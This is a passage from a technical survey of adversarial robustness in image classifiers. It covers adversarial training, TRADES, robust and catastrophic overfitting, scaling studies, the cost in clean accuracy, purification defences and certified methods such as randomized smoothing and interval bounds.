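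Even so, human vision is good evidence that no general barrier prevents robustness to small perturbations, and none of these theorems gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for photographs at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A team planning to fix a classifier has more reason to worry about collecting enough suitable training images.

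## Training on adversarial examples: gains, limits and cost in accuracy

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter each batch of images based on the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images. This defence has held up better than most when outside researchers re-tested it, and the leading networks on RobustBench all rely on it. However, training takes several times as much computation, and the trained network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

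### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label and δ the change. The attack looks for the maximum inside the brackets, and training then tries to minimize it. If the bracketed value were close to zero for an image, no permitted change could fool the network on it. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee that no such change exists.

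Although the worst change depends on the weights, Danskin's theorem allows training to find that change, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient for the weights as usual. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum, but ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. The evidence that the method works anyway is experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

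Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical of recent work on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images.
2. Add a random change of up to 8/255 to every pixel value.
3. Run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, without changing the weights.
4. Compute the loss from the network's outputs on the attacked and the original images.
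5. Update the weights to lower that loss.
6. Update a running average of the weights, which changes more smoothly than the weights themselves.
7. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

One random start per image is enough, because the attack will start from a new point when the same image comes round again.

The attack accounts for most of the cost. A forward pass computes the network's outputs. A backward pass costs about as much as one forward pass if it yields only the gradient for the image, and about twice as much if it also yields the gradient for the weights. An ordinary training step therefore costs about three forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for an adversarial one:

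| Work for one batch | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward pass and one image gradient | 20 |
| Outputs on the original images, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Outputs on the original and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, through both sets of outputs | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Training therefore takes about nine times as much computation per batch. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' method, which uses seven attack steps and computes the loss only on the attacked images, takes the equivalent of 17 forward passes, or nearly six times as much computation as ordinary training.

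A robust network also has to be larger. The boundary between two classes must avoid the small box of permitted changes around every image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same designs were accurate after ordinary training.

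### TRADES and the number that sets the balance

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses attacked images only. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES, from 2019, rewards the network separately for being right on the original image and for keeping its answer steady under attack:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The vector p(x) holds the class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves them. The second term does not involve the label. The number β sets how much weight is given to keeping the probabilities steady under attack. An invented example illustrates this with a picture of a cat and two classes, "cat" and "dog".

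| | Probability of "cat", original | Probability of "cat", attacked | First term | KL | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Network A has the lower loss when β = 1, but network B has the lower loss when β = 5, even though B is less confident on the unaltered picture and no more confident on the attacked one. A large β therefore favours less confident networks, and this lower confidence leads to some additional errors on clean images.

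One would expect a higher β to buy robust accuracy in return, but the exchange can be poor. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a transformer on CIFAR-10:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |
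| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points without improving robustness. In earlier work on WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that have dominated this test, robust accuracy was highest at β = 5. For a new design, trying several values, starting low, is probably better than copying the usual setting.

### Robust overfitting

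Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it continues for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tests it with twenty-step PGD. It reduces the size of the weight updates at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Robust accuracy on the test images jumps immediately, then drops substantially over the following epochs, so the final network is less robust than an earlier version.

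The only way to notice this is to attack held-out images during training. One record-holding team of 2023 set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. This takes little compute because the held-out set is small.

Adding training images addresses the underlying problem, that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs are too few. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on these photographs alone and got 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine out of ten training images came from an image generator, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. They were almost as high with generated images only. When training with generated images, Wu and colleagues used the final version of each network instead of stopping early. A WideResNet would probably gain less, because transformers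 need more data than convolutional networks, but synthetic images have raised its scores considerably too.

It is unclear what the generated images contribute. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10, so their pictures may resemble the test images more closely than photographs taken in real use would. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) cites earlier work on whether this resemblance inflates RobustBench scores. A team with its own kind of images may not see the same gain.

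### The sudden collapse of one-step training

The attack steps take most of the training time, so using only one reduces the compute to about five forward passes by the count above, less than twice that of ordinary training. Single-step training can work well for small budgets, because the loss is then nearly linear within the budget and one step finds almost the same change as PGD. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it often fails in a way called catastrophic overfitting.

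Pan's paper follows this failure closely. A ResNet-18 trained with one-step attacks had been correct on about 45% of held-out images under ten-step PGD. One epoch later, it was correct on 0.5%. Nothing in the training log looked wrong, because the network still resisted the one-step attack. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these saves:

- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
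- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
- the cosine similarity between the one-step change and the PGD change fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack now pushed images in a direction unrelated to the dangerous one.

From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images. A weak test can hide this problem. Accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under a three-step attack, while a ten-step attack caused errors on nearly every image. The training had unintentionally produced gradient masking.

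Pan then looked at why training does not repair the damage. Moving the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The loss is nearly flat along this path, so its gradient does little to move the weights back. The running average changed too slowly to collapse and kept 44–46% accuracy throughout.

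To recover from a collapse, the program replaces the weights with their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, this accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of each collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the replacement an epoch too late and led to 7.94%.

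The table compares training methods for the same small network at 8/255. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over several runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| LIET, the best earlier one-step method on CIFAR-10's harder relatives | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| Pan's one-step method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
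| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain one-step training keeps 37% only because the program saves the best version from before the collapse. Pan's method matches the result of multi-step PGD training in roughly half the time, at 1.05 hours per run against about two. Much of this result comes from two extra terms in the loss that keep outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Without resets, the method collapsed in two of four runs.

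The evidence for the reset is limited. It was triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and never on the other datasets. As Pan points out, four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also does not work for plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. In one collapsed run, the collapse did not show up on the held-out images. Anyone who uses a one-step method should test the final network with a strong attack, and train it more than once.

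### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to about 75% in nine years. The table gives the main steps. The ImageNet figures use a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack except the first, which Mądry and colleagues measured with 20 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Year | Network | Type | Clean | Robust |
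|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | Wide ResNet | convolutional | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | convolutional | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | convolutional | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | The same with MeanSparse | convolutional | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | ViT-L/2 | transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | 2023 | ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem | convolutional | 76.9% | 57.3% |
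| ImageNet | 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The two MeanSparse networks still led RobustBench in mid-2026, when the site's newest network was from 2024. The best convolutional score on ImageNet is probably somewhat higher than 57.3%, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a larger ConvNeXt with MeanSparse as sixth in RobustBench's ranking.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step after adversarial training. For each channel, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the values that enter the activation function, then replaces every value within a chosen distance of the mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 0.2 and the chosen distance is 0.25, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.2, while an input of 0.6 passes unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information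 about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. The step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

These last gains are more doubtful than the other results in the table. The gradient is zero within the flattened range, as it was with the rounded pixel in the earlier example, so the three of AutoAttack's four attacks that follow gradients may fail there. Amini and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, but on a ResNet-18 rather than the two leading models. No outside team appears to have published one against those models. Until someone does, 73.71% is the safer figure for the best convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

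### Convolution against transformers

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' transformer is clearly more accurate than the WideResNets on clean images and, excluding MeanSparse, 1.3 points more accurate under attack. Part of its lead comes from long training, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set. With 2,000 passes, a smaller transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 70.69% of a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. But that WideResNet was too large for the amount of training it received. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% using a smaller WideResNet with 79 million parameters. At similar sizes, the transformer and the WideResNet were about equally robust, and the transformer was about one point more accurate on clean images.

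The training recipe matters more than this choice, at least on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started with a small ConvNeXt and a small vision transformer (ViT) and improved the training in three stages. They also gave both networks a convolutional stem, a few small, overlapping convolutions that replace a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255.

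| Training | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Starting from an ordinary trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| With heavily altered training images as well | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Better training raised each network's score by 12 to 14 points, and the final difference between them was 1.4 points. Older adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which are about the same size, reach only 33–36%. Starting from an ordinary network is useful for anyone who already has one, because its weights, though fragile, still save the early stages of training. Singh and colleagues also found that training with one attack step gave 46.4% and training with two gave 47.5%, so the one-step version, which takes less compute, loses little at this smaller budget.

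Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side also raised the larger ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack from 56.1% to the 57.3% in the earlier table, even though larger images give an ℓ∞ attacker more pixels to change.

### How far scale can go

Networks with more parameters, trained on more images, kept setting records, so Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far scaling could improve results. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They measured the quality of the image generators by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero when the two match perfectly. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

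They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic data, the main one is

L = A/N^p + B/D^q + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer image quality raises E and changes B.

Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. According to the formula, as compute increases, the loss is lowest if the network and the dataset grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the best network is about 9 times larger and the best dataset has about 11 times as many images. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile if it will classify many images later.

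Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by using it to train several networks. One was the compact network that beat a much larger one, and another, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%. Their largest run used 500 million synthetic images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one, and produced the 73.71% network.

Even with unlimited perfect images, the fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and they forecast that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations. That is up to a billion times the compute of their own best network, and would keep 25,000 of the best processors of the time running for about 3,000 years.

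An extrapolation across nine powers of ten can easily be wrong. The experiments cover one family of networks, one dataset and one way of training, and a small error in the fitted exponents would greatly change the compute estimate. The transformer at 74.97% shows that other designs may follow a different curve. The forecast is best read as an argument against relying on more compute alone, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and designs.

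### Attacked images that people also mislabel

A ceiling near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images may no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified, either under AutoAttack or without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the originals.

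An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the recorded label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, an attacked horse looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

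| | All 10,000 attacked images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures are upper limits because they assume that people would get all the other 7,371 images right. They also come from only three people, who knew the purpose of the study. These people mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack did not cause every mistake. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be partly luck.

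The main finding is still credible because it fits what attacks do to robust networks. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can make an ordinary network misclassify a picture, whereas a network trained to ignore such patterns fails only when the picture starts to look like something else. On a 32 × 32 image, a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough for that. The best networks are therefore somewhat closer to human performance than their scores suggest, though 79% is still far below 96%. As an unwelcome side effect, someone who wants to mislead people can use a robust network to design the picture.

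### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. The next table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between these networks and the best ordinary network on public leaderboards, the median one, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

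| Test and budget | Networks | Clean | Robust | Against the best | Against the median | Same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
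| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network is CoCa, an image-and-text model with a quite different design, and most of its lead is unrelated to robustness. The comparison is still useful for choosing a network, because a team that doesn't expect attacks gives up 12 to 29 points of accuracy on average if it picks a typical robust network for these ℓ∞ tests over the best ordinary one.

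Comparing networks of the same design is a better way to judge adversarial training, but Bunzel could do this for only 90 networks. For another 94, nobody had published the design's accuracy under ordinary training, so the comparison uses a related design. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% under ordinary training. The larger network would probably do slightly better, which would make the loss in accuracy larger. On CIFAR-100, only ten of the 38 matches are exact, so neither of the last two figures is very reliable.

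Differences in training data also make the comparison less reliable. Many recent robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, while most ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were trained on just the standard 50,000. Training the same architecture with and without adversarial examples on the same images avoids this problem. When Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. This 7.9-point drop is almost the same as Bunzel's average for exact matches on CIFAR-10.

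A loss of 8 points raises the error rate from about 4% to about 12%, so the robust network makes three times as many mistakes on clean images. The best recent networks do much better than this average. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, and Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 95.76%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, which is still 13 points below the best ordinary network and about 5 below the median.

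### Other budgets and other norms

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and even changes of that kind do more damage as they get larger. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained with a budget of 4/255, has 75.9% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy falls to 66.9% at a budget of 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget only to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. The decline can be more abrupt, as with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which lost most of its accuracy soon after the budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

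The protection carries over only partly to other norms, and how much depends on the network's design. Singh and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, including a ResNet-50 from earlier work, with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
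|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.88% | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

Changing the first layer of the small ConvNeXt barely affected its ℓ∞ score but added about ten points under each of the other norms. Singh and colleagues could not explain why. The larger transformer is 1.5 points behind the larger ConvNeXt on the norm used in training and 7 to 9 points ahead on the others, so the better choice depends on which attacks the user expects. A network can also be trained against several norms at once, but it does worse on each norm than a network trained against that norm alone.

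Changes to a few pixels are the hardest to defend against. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tests defended CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that can change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. Several attacks cut the accuracy of a WideResNet trained against ℓ2 changes to about 7–14%. This is unsurprising, because changing 20 pixels can produce an ℓ2 change of up to 7.7, far beyond the usual training limit of 0.5. A smaller network trained specifically against sparse changes still got about a third of its answers right under the stronger attacks. Weaker attacks overestimated its robustness, putting its accuracy at about 75%.

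## Filtering the image, and proving that small changes cannot alter the label

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and does not prove that a network will resist untried attacks. Filtering the image before it reaches the network takes much less computation. Other methods provide a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated size limit can alter the label of a particular image.

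### Blurring and compression

Blurring and JPEG compression weaken the fine patterns that many attacks produce. If a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, a change that alternates between +8 and −8 brightness steps shrinks to about 2.7 steps, but a change of +8 across a whole strip passes through at full strength. An attacker who includes the filter in the gradient calculation will find such broad patterns automatically. If the filter has no usable gradient, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that this still works well against blurring and JPEG.

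The attacker can also make the change larger to compensate for the filter. If a filter halves every change, an attack of 6/255 still reaches the classifier as 3/255, which is more than enough to fool an ordinary network. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced an ordinary ResNet-20 to 12.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 1/255.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of about 8/255. The bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges sharp.

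| Defence | Clean | One step | Ten steps | 50 steps, averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG compression | 70.0% | 12.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Bilateral filter, applied 10 times | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Random noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then 10 filters | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filters | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
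| Fast adversarial training instead | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

JPEG and the bilateral filter offer almost no protection on their own. In the last four rows, the ten-step attack caused fewer errors than the single-step attack, so it was probably too weak. The last column is the most informative, and in it a form of adversarial training that needs little compute beats every filter.

Suresh and colleagues built the filter into the network by giving the first layer 256 large filters of 15 × 15 pixels, followed by max pooling. This raised the ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.41% to 55.14% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.26% to 83.09%. However, the perturbation budget was an eighth of the usual one, and the new layer gave no robustness on ImageNet without adversarial training.

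### Gaussian noise followed by a bilateral filter

Stalder and colleagues presented their combined defence at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. In both training and use, the defence adds random noise to every pixel value and then applies the bilateral filter many times. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 brightness steps, nearly six times the attacker's budget.

Stalder and colleagues start their explanation from the region of misclassified altered images around the original photograph. They fix the region's volume and ask which shape would help an attacker most. Against noise, the best shape is a compact ball, because an image at its centre will probably stay inside when noise is added. Against a filter, which pulls the image back towards the original, the best shape is a thin thread that reaches close to the original. An attacker facing both defences needs a ball close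 to the original, because noise easily moves an image out of a thread and a filter easily pulls one out of a distant ball. Such a nearby ball is less likely to exist. The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which they admit no real filter does.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. In the last column of the table, noise alone adds 11.8 points and the filter alone adds 1.0, but together they add 18.7. The effect disappeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255, where the combination scored 37.1% and noise alone scored 36.1%.

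The next table shows what happened when they added the defence to adversarially trained WideResNets.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 90.12% | 64.40% | |
| The same with noise and filter | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 93.04% | 71.41% | |
| The same with noise and filter | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16, the earlier record | 93.68% | 73.71% | |

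Stalder and colleagues rank their largest network second on RobustBench, based on the standard test. But Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that the benchmark excludes randomized defences because random choices make standard attacks much less effective. When the attack averages over the noise, the network's score drops to 73.00%, slightly below the earlier record.

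The reduction in computation is more convincing. The largest network needed about 35% of the record-holder's training compute, and 100 passes of the filter add less than 0.1% to the computation needed to classify an image. The smaller network gained 6.5 points even under the averaged attack.

Stalder and colleagues tested the randomness only lightly with adaptive attacks. One attack averaged over only two noise draws per step, whereas the attack that broke ME-Net used 40. Another left out the noise and attacked the filtered image directly. The unusually large gains at bigger budgets then disappeared, so the team suspects the filter causes some gradient masking. The defence still improved accuracy, but a stronger attack could well lower the 73.00%.

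### Cleaning by diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, a well-known defence, adds noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses the generator to remove the noise. The result goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no new training.

DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 74%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) then computed the gradients through the whole cleaning process and measured 46.84%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-test with a result of 45.83%. Both figures are close to the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

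The first tests went wrong because the cleaning takes dozens of steps, and computing a gradient through all of them needs too much memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that AutoAttack fails here because the gradients tend to vanish or explode and the randomness is large. Ignoring the cleaning when computing the gradient also works poorly, because the generator visibly changes even clean images. Testers now store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the rest as needed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 gradient calculations per image.

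Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested these defences with the random choices fixed and known to the attacker, and concluded that the defences cannot really remove adversarial changes. In a small test of a nine-step version, *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The attack took two days on two A100 processors. Researchers still disagree about how to score a defence whose answers change from run to run, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

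Diffusion defences, like blurring, have difficulty removing broad patterns. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, reduced accuracy under two standard diffusion defences to 0.0%. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of using a norm budget, so this result is only weak evidence about accuracy at 8/255.

### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also provide a proof, if the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses these settings for CIFAR-10:

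1. Train the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the image to be classified, and find the label that the network gives most often.
3. Make 10,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. Calculate a lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that would get it, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
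5. If p is below 0.5, give no answer. Otherwise give the label, with a certified ℓ2 radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from the case where the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the cat side, the image is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, and moving it that far towards the boundary brings the vote to 50%. A flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape the image can move at least as far before "cat" loses its majority.

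If 9,930 of the 10,000 copies are labelled "cat", p is about 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can alter the result of the vote. A change of 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate covers uniform changes of up to about 2.7/255.

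Using more copies barely increases the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only 0.80, and reaching 1.74 would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. Tripling the noise would also give a radius of 1.74 at p = 0.99, but noise that strong hides most of the picture, and few images would reach that value of p.

The network must learn to handle the noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a version of randomized smoothing that uses a different kind of noise and certifies an ℓ1 budget. At a budget of 0.5, an earlier method certified 55.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the network was trained with noise, but only 10.6% when it wasn't, which is about the same as guessing. The best earlier method certified 69.8%, and one on ImageNet certified 42.8%. The paper's own method uses a linear approximation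 of the network and certifies images nearly ten times faster.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that smoothing is unsuitable for critical uses because up to 0.1% of certificates may be false. This objection seems weak, because reducing the risk to one in a million only about doubles the number of copies needed in a unanimous vote. Their complaint about running time is more serious. Smoothing needs thousands of passes per image, which is too many for most live systems, and most published tests cover 1,000 images or fewer.

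### Networks whose output changes slowly

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change, needs no vote. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The √2 is needed because one score can fall while the other rises. If L = 1 and the scores are 3.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", the radius is 0.7/1.41 = 0.49. Both scores come from the ordinary forward pass, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

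L is hard to keep small. The simplest bound on it is the product of all the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can double a change, this bound gives L = 1,024, and the radius shrinks to 0.0005. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Training also has to reward large gaps between the scores, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny changes.

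This constraint is hard to satisfy with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, +1 or −1 (assuming the image wraps around at its edges). Such a filter merely shifts the image, so their network, LipNeXt, uses shifts instead of convolutions. Convolutions that mix several channels are less restricted, and BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, uses them. The constraint is even harder to satisfy with transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

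### Interval bounds

Interval bounds suit the ℓ∞ norm, which gives every pixel value its own permitted range. The method carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, each new range is centred on the layer's ordinary output and extends on either side by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

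Suppose two pixel values are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 0.4. If the correct class leads by a − b − 0.5, bounding a and b separately gives a lowest possible lead of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.1, because a − b equals 2x₂ and x₂ is at least 0.3. The calculation combined the lowest a with the highest b, which would require x₁ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at the same time.

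This slack builds up over many layers. An exact check would avoid it, but exact checking is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time can grow exponentially with network size. Verification programs use tighter bounds and split difficult cases into smaller ones.

Training the network to keep the bounds tight also helps. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network to imitate an adversarially trained copy on attacked images while keeping its worst-case interval bounds favourable. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained copy had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verification program could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. The new network had 53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified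 accuracy.

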